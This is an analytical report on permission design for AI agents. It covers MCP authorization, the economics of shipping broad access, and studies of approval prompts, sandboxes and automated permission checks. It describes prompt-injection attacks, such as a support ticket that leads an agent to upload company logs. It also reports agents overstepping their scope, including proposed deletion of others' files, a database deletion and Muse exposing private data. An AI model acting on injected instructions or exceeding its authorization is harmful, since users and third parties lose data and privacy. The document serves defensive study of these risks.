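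The rule also includes scopes the host has requested, whether or not the user granted them. Read literally, this means a user who refuses `files:write` on one consent screen will see it again on the next, even if the agent now needs something unrelated.

Step-up only helps if products support it. In the forum post *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a user of the coding agent Cursor reported that it displayed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to grant the missing scope without logging out and connecting again. Developers whose users have such a host have good reason to request every scope at the first login. On the server side, SamMorrowDrums (2026), in *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*, proposed TypeScript SDK code that would let developers declare the scopes each tool needs. The proposal came on March 4, 2026, more than three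 months after the specification introduced step-up.

### Roots, a boundary without enforcement

The first version of the protocol included a feature called Roots, which looked like a limit on file access. A host could use it to tell a server which directories or files to work in, such as the folder of the project a programmer had open. The server requested the list with `roots/list`, and the host could notify the server when the list changed.

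The roots list never restricted which folders a server could open. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026) points out that the specification called the list "informational guidance" and didn't require servers to respect it. A local server running with its user's permissions could open any folder the user could, including folders that weren't on the list. A server rejected paths outside the list only if its author had written it to do so.

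Van Gent proposed deprecating Roots in April 2026 because few hosts implemented it, few servers relied on it and other methods did the same job more explicitly. He also argued that removing it would slightly improve security, since it exposed the layout of the user's files to servers. The July version adopted the proposal. Deprecated features stay in the specification for at least twelve months. However, according to the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, a connection using the new version has no channel for the old server-to-host request.

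His suggested replacements include server configuration and tool parameters, but configuration is a much stronger limit. The user sets it before the server starts, and the server can refuse access to anything outside the chosen folder. The model fills in tool parameters, so a prompt injection can make it choose a different folder. Users lose no protection when Roots is removed, but anyone who wants a firm boundary around a local server still needs a sandbox or a server that checks paths itself.

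### Neglect or sensible sequencing

MCP's growth is easier to track by downloads than by users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts SDK downloads at more than 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. The protocol's own release post of the same day gives a figure close to half a billion, and reports more than one billion total downloads each for the TypeScript and Python SDKs. Automated systems download an SDK again each time they rebuild a program, so neither post's figures measure the number of people or running servers. The trend is still clear enough to compare with the protocol's version history.

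| Version | Main change for permissions | Months after launch | Adoption at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No authorization framework | 0 | A few experimental servers |
| 2025-03-26 | Optional OAuth framework; read-only and destructive labels | 4 | Five or six competing server directories |
| 2025-06-18 | Separate authorization server; tokens tied to one server | 7 | No comparable count |
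| 2025-11-25 | Hosts can request further scopes as needed | 12 | Thousands of servers; nearly 2,000 in the official registry |
| 2026-07-28 | Issuer checks; union rule for scopes | 20 | 400 to 500 million SDK downloads a month |

MCP's creators defended their order of work in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, recorded while the March 2025 version was still a draft. The interviewer asked about scopes fine enough to cover only certain emails, or emails to one person. The creators accepted that such scopes might be needed but wanted a concrete case that the existing protocol couldn't handle. They reasoned that "adding is easy" in protocol design, but removing a feature is hard because it breaks software that depends on it.

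Later events partly support the designers' decision to launch without authorization. The protocol adopted Roots and Dynamic Client Registration early and is now phasing both out. Its first authorization design was replaced in less than three months. If the designers had written a full permission system in November 2024, they would probably have had more to withdraw. They also didn't hide the omission, and they had an authorization draft within six weeks.

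However, some of the rework was avoidable. Hanson identified the main flaw in the authorization design in January 2025 by reading the proposal, before anyone had deployed it. The creators did not fully take the expert advice they had, and they conceded in the same interview that authorization had been "a bit more top down" than their usual practice of waiting for real cases.

The claim that nobody was using the protocol yet also soon stopped being true. Stack Overflow's interviewer recalled first hearing of MCP in January 2025 and almost immediately finding that everybody was talking about it. Latent Space's interviewer credited part of the launch's success to example servers that people copied and expanded. While MCP was catching on, the only published version had no authorization, and developers were copying examples written for that version.

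Sequencing is therefore a good explanation for the launch and a reasonable one for most of 2025. It doesn't explain why authorization is still optional for every kind of server at 400 million downloads a month. Compatibility is a better explanation, since a blanket requirement would make many existing servers noncompliant, including harmless ones. The designers could avoid much of that problem by requiring authorization only for web servers that can change something or that hold a credential for another service. But they have also found that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, and a standard becomes more valuable with each server that joins, so they have a reason to keep joining easy. The next version of the Model Context Protocol is planned for March 30, 2027.

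## Why shipping broad access first pays for the platform

The designers of the Model Context Protocol, like any company whose product becomes more useful as other people connect to it, have a reason to keep joining easy. Researchers described this incentive and its effect on security long before AI agents existed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do. His first example was cash-machine fraud. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks suffered much less fraud than the European ones despite spending less on security, because they had a motive to spend the money well.

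*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) reviews the research that followed. Neither paper discusses AI agents, so applying their findings to agents requires inference, and some of these inferences are safer than others.

### Early arrival and the goodwill of developers

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Anderson adds that software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and that users find it expensive to switch. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company gains a great deal by entering early. He thinks it is often rational for a vendor to decide "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

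Agent integrations have a network effect because each new MCP server makes hosts more useful, and each new host gives server developers more potential users. An agent company is less certain to gain lasting dominance by arriving early. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the company's personal agent starts with what ChatGPT remembers about the user and then learns how they like to work. A rival would have to learn all of this from scratch. But a server written for MCP works with any host that supports the protocol, so its developer isn't tied to one assistant. Being early may have mattered more for the protocol than for any single product that uses it.

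A platform also has to appeal to the developers who extend it. Anderson used this to explain why Microsoft released Windows 95 and 98 with little security. Compulsory security would have made developers' work harder and the platform less attractive to them. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

The Windows NT case closely resembles that of MCP database servers whose setup instructions call for root or superuser access. In both, developers bypassed a narrower permission that existed. We can only infer the motive, though, because a public repository rarely records why its author asked for root. The evidence about the protocol itself is more direct, since its designers know that authorization already takes up most of developers' integration time.

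Anderson and Moore expect this pattern to reverse once a platform has captured its market, when it tends to add too much security in order to lock customers in. Google may be an early case. Smith reported in November that Google will make agents use its own Workspace servers. Those servers ask for approval before sending mail, but the requirement would also give Google more control over how outside agents reach its customers. So a platform that later narrows access hasn't necessarily begun to bear more of the risk.

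Network effects can delay security protections as well as rush products to market. Anderson and Moore point out that some security technologies are worth little until many people adopt them, so everyone waits for someone else to go first. Secure versions of the internet's naming and routing systems had this problem. SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers securely, avoided it because a firm could benefit from using it internally even if no one else had adopted it.

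MCP's step-up requests for extra scopes seem to have the same difficulty. Server developers gain little by splitting permissions finely if popular hosts can't request the missing ones, and few servers make step-up requests, so host developers gain little by supporting them. This is an inference from the slow support for the feature, which could also have ordinary engineering causes.

### Risks that buyers can't see and others bear

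Buyers could break this pattern by paying more for careful products, but only if they could recognise them. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, even though buyers would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew was good. Buyers then notice that only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $1,000.

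Two mail agents can produce the same summary when one has read-only access and the other can delete the mailbox, so a developer who spent an extra month on narrow permissions has little to show for it in a demonstration. Akerlof's account of used cars fits this case only partly, because a consent screen lists the scopes an agent requests and a patient buyer can detect an excessive one. The account better explains faults the screen doesn't reveal, such as a server that doesn't check who is calling, poor token storage, or a model that often obeys injected instructions. Users more often accept a broad scope because they aren't paying attention or have no alternative to click on than because the information is hidden.

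Anderson and Moore add that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is. We can safely infer the same about agent vendors, because nobody can list in advance every sentence that might mislead a language model.

The last mechanism is the externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose choice causes it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that a person might spend $100 on software to protect their own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using it to flood Amazon's website with traffic. People spend on security mainly to prevent their own losses.

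Agents fit this description well, since the accounts they open hold information from other people, who can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. A mailbox contains messages from people who never agreed to let an agent read them. The car-rental firms that lost their recent bookings in the PocketOS deletion had not chosen the coding agent that caused it. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports, based on internal instructions, that it maps its users' contacts, including people who don't use it.

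Companies that supply integrations also affect one another's incentive to secure them. Anderson and Moore describe a city where each family guards one stretch of the wall, so its safety in a siege depends on the laziest family. Likewise, an agent with ten connectors may leak everything through the least secure one. If each connector independently had a 98% chance of being secure, all ten would be secure only 82% of the time. Other suppliers' weak connectors reduce how much a good connector protects users, so its supplier has less reason to work on security. How closely real connectors follow this pattern depends on whether the host keeps their data separate.

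### A launch decision in numbers

These incentives can lead a firm to launch when society would be better off if it waited. Suppose building narrow permissions delays a launch by d weeks. Each week of earlier launch is worth g to the firm and b to society, including the firm. Narrow permissions lower the probability of a serious loss, L, by Δp, which reduces the expected loss by ΔpL. The firm bears a share s of that loss, and users and outsiders bear the rest.

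The firm launches with broad access if

dg > sΔpL,

while society prefers the early launch only if

db > ΔpL.

In a hypothetical example, building narrow permissions first delays a launch by eight weeks, and each week of delay costs the firm $2 million and society $4 million. Narrow permissions lower the probability of a $500 million loss by 0.1, and the firm would pay 5% of that loss. The firm ships with broad access because it gains $16 million by avoiding the delay and adds only $2.5 million to its expected costs. Waiting would be better for society, since the added expected loss of $50 million exceeds the $32 million gained by shipping early.

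| Case | Firm compares | Firm's choice | Society compares | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $16m and $2.5m | Ship | $32m and $50m | Wait |
| Firm bears 40% of the loss | $16m and $20m | Wait | $32m and $50m | Wait |
| Each week is worth $8m to society | $16m and $2.5m | Ship | $64m and $50m | Ship |
| Each week is worth $8m to society and the firm bears 40% | $16m and $20m | Wait | $64m and $50m | Ship |
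| The delay is one week | $2m and $2.5m | Wait | $4m and $50m | Wait |

The firm releases early if its share of the losses is below 32% and waits if it is above, because 32% of $50 million is $16 million. Laws and contracts can raise that share, but a higher share isn't always better. If each week of an agent's use is worth $8 million to society, early release is efficient, yet a firm that had to pay 40% of the loss would delay it. The firm's choice matches the efficient one for every length of delay when s equals g/b, meaning the firm bears the same fraction of the losses as it receives of the benefits. That fraction is 50% with the starting numbers and 25% when a week is worth $8 million to society.

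The length of the delay matters as much as the firm's share of the loss. With the starting numbers, the firm launches early with broad access whenever narrow permissions would take more than 1.25 weeks, but an early launch is better for society only if they would take more than 12.5 weeks. Between those limits, the firm launches early when it should wait. If better tools cut the work to a week, the firm would wait without any change in the law.

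The calculation also assumes that the firm knows Δp. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A firm that has seen no serious incident may put Δp at 0.02 when it is really 0.1. It would then expect a total loss of only $10 million and launch even if it were liable for all of it.

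The calculation assumes a constant weekly gain, which understates the pressure on a firm whose rival is about to launch, since a few weeks might then decide who gets the customers. But it also leaves out the damage done by narrowing access later. Removing a broad scope breaks the other products that have come to rely on it, which is a reason not to launch early. The firm may disregard most of this damage too, because developers have to do much of the repair work.

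### Competition and unpriced risk

Competition can reward safety as well as speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms decide how much training to add before competing for customers. An accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, costs the firm money. The provider loses nothing directly and gains from safety only because it can get a higher fee for a safer model.

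Tsoy finds that the provider may underinvest in safety. Its training helps every firm that uses the model, but bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain. The firms would sometimes be willing to pay jointly for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

Competition pushes the firms themselves the other way. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Some of its gain is their loss, so the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. In Tsoy's equations, a firm's own profit responds to a cut in its costs more strongly than the combined profit does, by a factor of

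(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of firms and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. That doesn't mean fiercer competition always produces more safety. Competition also shrinks each firm's profits, and in the model an additional rival lowers the amount of training the firms aim for on their own.

The model concerns safety training rather than permissions, which affects how far its conclusions apply here. A firm can make up for a provider's limited safety training with its own data. A developer building on Gmail can leave out a tool or add an approval step, but can't create a scope that Google doesn't offer, so gaps in a platform's permissions are harder to repair. Tsoy also assumes that the competing firms bear the losses from accidents, and the model's main measure of welfare doesn't directly count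 harm to consumers. If most of the loss falls on users and their contacts, as it can with an over-broad token, the same competition may reward an early launch instead.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of agents' work is falling faster than people's capacity to verify it is growing. A company will rationally leave work unchecked when checking costs more than the company's own share of the losses from a failure. Other people bear the rest of the risk, at no charge to the company. The paper calls this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the flawed work looks sound until something goes wrong.

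In their equation, the externality is the amount of agent work multiplied by the share that nobody verifies and by the degree to which agents depart from what people intended. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people check 600 of them, and the degree of departure is a tenth. The externality is then 40 units. If the agents' work doubles while people still check 600 units, the externality more than triples to 140, even though the agents are no less reliable.

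The argument gives a reason to expect weak approval steps, since approving a tool call is a form of verification and takes a person's time on every call. A narrow scope, once set, limits the unchecked work without taking more time for each action, though applying the argument to permissions is an inference. The equation counts all departures from intent alike, whether a misleading summary or a deleted mailbox, and it defines the risk without measuring it. For the launch calculation, it gives a reason to think that the loss from broad access will grow as people give agents more to do.

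### Dots and Muse

Two large companies launched personal agents three weeks apart, providing a recent test of the economic account. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, on September 29. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents the second launch as a challenge to the first. If the economic account is right, both products should offer broad access early and leave some user protections until later.

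Meta's AI agent, Muse, has wide access. Sheasha (2026), writing for Meta in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, says that testing Muse was the first time its developers had given software their inboxes, their calendars and a shell (a program that runs commands on a computer) and left it unattended. Muse connects to email, Instagram, Facebook and systems such as a user's car or home, and it can write its own connectors for other services that have a programming interface. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026), a short news article, reports that Muse also asks for access to shopping accounts and health data.

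OpenAI's launch text for dots, its always-on agents, advertised connections to "over 4,000 apps", as quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. But users choose which apps to connect, and the default access is narrower than the number suggests. When a dot looks for ways to help without being asked, it uses read-only tools to read the connected apps. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. These limits were part of the launch, which counts against the simplest version of the theory, that broad access ships first and limits come later.

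OpenAI widened the access on December 2. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot can now use saved passwords to sign in to websites. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the dot can do. Someone signed in through a website isn't restricted by scopes and can usually do whatever the account holder can, except where the site demands another check, so a saved login often grants more access than a connector to the same service would need. OpenAI says its defences against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk without removing it.

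Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* that on the same day OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan. The first release had covered the Pro and Business Premium plans, with a trial for large organisations. During the preview, an administrator had to switch Dots on, but from November 18 they became available by default to eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers unless an administrator opted out. The default makes Dots available without connecting anyone's mailbox, but an organisation has to act to keep the agent out, and busy administrators may not.

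Muse seems to have caught on quickly. Time described it as popular on October 6, four weeks after the launch. That doesn't show how much access users granted. It also doesn't show that broad access attracted them, since Meta can advertise to its vast existing audience. But if Muse won many of its users in those weeks, a delay could have left Meta with fewer of them.

The order in which Meta handled two protections fits the theory better. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, before release, Meta fixed a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at the company. Chen reports that Muse launched without its strongest privacy protection, Confidential VM, which Meta planned for later in 2026. Meta would have borne much of the loss from the flaw, while users bore more of the risk from the missing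 feature. This is suggestive at most, because repairing a flaw is often quicker than finishing a feature, and Meta could have chosen the same order for technical reasons alone.

Meta had also done a lot to contain damage. It runs each user's agent in an isolated part of a dedicated virtual machine, keeps real credentials away from the agent, and routes its outside communications through a checking system it can't override. Sheasha writes that most of the project's effort went into making the technology work safely. These measures make it harder for an attacker to steal a password or escape into other systems, but they offer less protection against an agent that misuses information it is allowed to have.

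Problems of that second kind soon appeared. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes posts by Meta employees who feared that Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that one employee received a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse also posted people's bank balances and that Meta called the incidents isolated. An agent must be able to read a message before it can remind anyone to answer it, so the Signal case shows how far Muse's access extended. A few posts by employees can't establish how often such incidents happen to users in general.

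### When restraint pays

A careless company can lose customers, so damage to its reputation should make it bear more of the loss than a court would impose. Meta's conduct supports this up to a point. Meta suspended the sharing feature for Muse after researchers reached 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). Replit and Railway also changed their products after customers publicised deleted databases. Arora and colleagues, cited by Anderson and Moore, found that vendors fixed publicly disclosed flaws faster. In all these cases, though, the product was already in use when the company acted, so concern for reputation brought limits sooner but not by launch.

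Companies can also try to prove their products' quality in advance, the usual solution to a market for lemons. Meta opened a public bounty programme with Muse that pays up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection affecting one user. Anderson and Moore suggest that the market price of a flaw could show buyers how hard a product is to break. A bounty is only a rough version of that price because the company sets the maximum, but a large bounty would be expensive to offer if attacks were easy.

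Less than a day before introducing its Dots agents, OpenAI postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot. The company then launched the agents on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The postponement is evidence that a leading company will sometimes delay a model for safety, but it didn't delay the product that needed access to people's accounts.

Google released its Gmail server without a sending tool, which is a better example for permissions. The launch calculation may explain why. Google already had Gmail's users, so it probably had little to gain from offering sending a few weeks earlier (a low g), and a mailbox disaster would have damaged its own product (a high s). A newcomer that connects to other companies' services has more to gain from speed and less of its own to lose. This explanation comes after the fact, and Google may simply have finished the reading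 tools first.

OpenAI's Presence, a service for businesses, is the clearest sign that agents with limited access can sell. Each agent starts with one job, such as resolving billing problems, and receives only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. OpenAI advertises 4,000 connections to individuals but sells least privilege to businesses, which can negotiate terms and have more staff to check them.

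A billing agent's needs are also easier to write down than a personal agent's, because the owner of a personal agent may ask it to book a flight in the morning and dispute a charge in the afternoon. OpenAI works with each Presence customer to choose the tasks, connect the systems and set the permissions, but a $20 subscription is unlikely to pay for that much work on one person's accounts.

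## Why narrow permissions are hard to build and to use

Even a company that paid for every mistake its agents made would find it difficult to limit their access, because some of the obstacles have little to do with money or motive.

### Needs that emerge during a task

Because an agent chooses its tools as it works, nobody can list in advance the permissions it will need. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) points out that users want this flexibility. They expect an agent to try another approach when it hits an error and to work out where to find information it lacks.

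Suppose a user asks an agent to move a client meeting to next week. The agent may need only the calendar. But if the invitation doesn't include the client's email address, the agent has to search the user's mail, and if the new date clashes with a flight, it may need an airline's website and a payment card. In those cases, the agent can't finish the task with a token limited to the calendar, but a token that covers everything such a request could require includes the payment card, which most of these requests never use.

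Companies often give an agent every permission its role might need. Noyan (2026) estimated the resulting excess access in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions weighted by risk. Compared with granting all 15, limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted access. Adding a second limit, the permissions a classifier predicted each task would need, raised the reduction to 84.4%, although that figure includes some access the tasks needed.

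Under MCP's step-up rule, a host can request scopes when it needs them instead of guessing in advance, but each request shows the user another consent screen.

An agent often has to infer the user's own limits too, because people rarely list what it must leave alone, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The agent should delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership, and the agent proposed deleting someone else's. Across the paper's tests of three coding agents, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Ownership permissions on the files could have prevented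 the proposed deletion without anyone stating the rule, but only if the storage service offered them.

### Permissions that the service doesn't offer

As with Gmail, an agent's developer can use only the permissions a service defines, and services mostly designed theirs for people. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) cites Google Drive and GitHub, whose roles include reader and maintainer. A human maintainer rarely uses everything the role allows, while an agent with the same role may try any of it within minutes. GitHub has since added tokens with narrower permissions, but an agent company can't make other services do the same.

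Finer scopes are also limited in what they can restrict. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth scope names only the operator, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent make transfers in general, and the scope doesn't restrict the amount or the recipient.

A bank could offer a scope for transfers of up to $500, but it would need separate scopes for other amounts and recipients. Twenty amounts and fifty recipients would require 1,000 scopes. Some limits can't be set beforehand. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a request include exact values, but Sharma and colleagues point out that each call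 then needs its own authorization, which brings back the problem of asking the user at every step.

### Harmless separately, dangerous together

Even a well-designed scope covers only one service at a time. Errico and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta", which they credit to Willison, for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. In their example, a customer files a support ticket asking the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouses, zip them and upload them to a web address for analysis. Reading tickets, querying logs and uploading files can all be normal support work, but together they let a stranger copy the company's data.

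The ticketing company can't refuse this combination because it doesn't know what else the agent can reach. The host is better placed because it holds all the connections, but it has many combinations to consider. Noyan's 15 permissions make 105 pairs, not counting larger sets.

Noyan tested bans on dangerous combinations of permissions, derived from the fictional company's written policy. The bans added no measurable benefit while the task classifier was working. With the classifier bypassed, they cut three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Because the test checked each task's full set of permissions before the task began, it couldn't distinguish an agent that would leak a document from one that would read it and then send an unrelated email. Noyan concludes that such bans have to operate while the agent is running and need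 more finely divided permissions.

In *The Agent Access Model*, published on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock proposes a running check called the Trust Ratchet. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two internal ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. Before the system releases the ledger data, it cuts off the agent's access to the processor and to outside support for the rest of the task, but leaves the approved finance channel open. Silverlock acknowledges that a broadly written policy would also block harmless actions. The method also requires someone to mark the ledgers as sensitive beforehand.

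### Asking the user

If nobody can settle the permissions beforehand, the software can prompt the user for them. Early Android phones did this at installation, showing a list of every permission an app requested, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined these screens through an internet survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

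Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment an app needs them. A user can refuse an app's request for their location and still use the rest of the app. Wu and colleagues argue that this approach suits phones because an app asks for only a few permissions. An agent may need several pieces of personal information to answer one question, so the same approach produces many permission requests.

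Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate could reflect good judgment. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

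The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. That can't explain the decline within sessions, but the people who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click through them quickly. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Users also turn prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Adding an approval step to the many open-source MCP applications that lack one would therefore probably protect people less than it appears to.

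People also misjudge requests when they do consider them. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, and five of the questions included data the task didn't need. Participants could allow or refuse, either once or permanently. Only 3.0% never shared unnecessary data, and 18.7% made the appropriate choice for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Participants also withheld too much, refusing to share Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases. The researchers had asked about privacy at the start and attached a warning to every question, so ordinary users may well do worse. But the data was imaginary, and people may guard their real records more closely.

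### Sandboxes in place of prompts

A sandbox that confines a program to its own folder can remove many permission prompts, because the program doesn't need approval for every edit inside that folder. It also works however tired the user is. A similar restriction stopped the `DROP TABLE` command in the MAP database experiment. Anthropic describes Claude Code's sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

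Strict sandboxes also make agents worse at their work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each. Their strictest policy removed administrator rights, made most of the file system read-only and allowed network traffic only to listed addresses. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Blocked agents ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer more often than they gave up early, which was rare.

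Seven of the tasks became impossible under the policy, which could explain up to 7.9 percentage points of an agent's drop in success rate. The researchers found a permitted solution to each of the other 82, but had to write new ones for 32. So the agents with the largest drops often failed tasks that still had a permitted solution. Most of GPT-5.6 Luna's drop came from losing administrator rights, which alone reduced its success rate from 71.9% to 56.6%. The full policy reduced it to 53.9%.

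Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, which they discovered only when commands failed. Explaining the limits to agents might reduce the losses, though the study didn't test this. It also didn't measure how much harm the policies would prevent, so its results cover only the drawbacks of a strict sandbox.

Running an agent in a sandbox doesn't limit what its credentials allow. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, by the access-control vendor Permit.io, points out that a fully isolated agent with a broad GitHub token can still do whatever the token allows on GitHub. Developers often overlook credentials they never deliberately gave the agent, such as those in a command-line program or browser that is already logged in.

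### Permissions derived from the task

Noyan's classifier reads the task description and selects the agent's credentials before the agent starts. An attacker who later hijacks the agent can't use a credential it never received. Noyan compared RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, with the general-purpose Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks. RoBERTa-large granted at least one unnecessary credential on 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. For Haiku, the rates were 42% and 11%.

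Before the experiments, Noyan set a minimum standard for a system that blocks tasks. It had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and its average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) had to be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of six settings. The classifier is also vulnerable to attackers who can alter the task description it reads.

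Sharma and colleagues have each service work out what the task allows. Their system, PAuth, handles the Citi and Chase payment as follows.

1. The user submits the task, and both banks receive its text.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the text into the call it should expect. Chase expects a transfer to Citi equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from.
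4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $100 and includes the envelope.
5. Chase checks the signature, the recipient and the arithmetic, then makes the transfer. If the agent had asked for $101 or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user.

In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. It saved the user many approvals, since 44 of the tasks needed at least three tool calls. However, the researchers built the benchmark themselves and assumed that each task was unambiguous. A request to delete "the old files" would have to be clarified first, perhaps by restating the task and asking the user to confirm it. Every service involved would also have to run a language model and issue or check the envelopes, so Chase couldn't verify the payment above unless Citi took part.

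An agent could write its own list of permissions without waiting for the services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this is circular, since a prompt injection that controls the agent could make it grant itself more access. Even without an attacker, models don't yet choose permissions well. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to decide which files a task should be able to read, write or execute. According to the summary in *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the models often left out necessary permissions and included unnecessary ones.

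### Predicting what the user would allow

A model can also learn a person's preferences and answer the prompts for them. Wu and colleagues built one that combines a user's earlier choices with those of similar people. It correctly predicted 85.1% of participants' permanent choices. It would have shared 15.2% of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8% of what they wanted to share. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when only predictions with high confidence were used, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

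Participants chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions used for this test, so a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model was right 66.9% of the time with no record of a user's choices, and 77.7% of the time with a record from one to four queries. It was less accurate on some of the most sensitive data. For payment details, its accuracy was 59.1%, and it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed.

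The model is trained to predict what people choose, and in the same study people often chose to share too much. Even a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes without giving them a chance to reconsider.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, then judges whether the user has authorized each risky action. It doesn't see tool results, because those may contain injected instructions. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers caught 13.6%. In earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the agent's instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "Clean up the PR" (a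 proposed code change) doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

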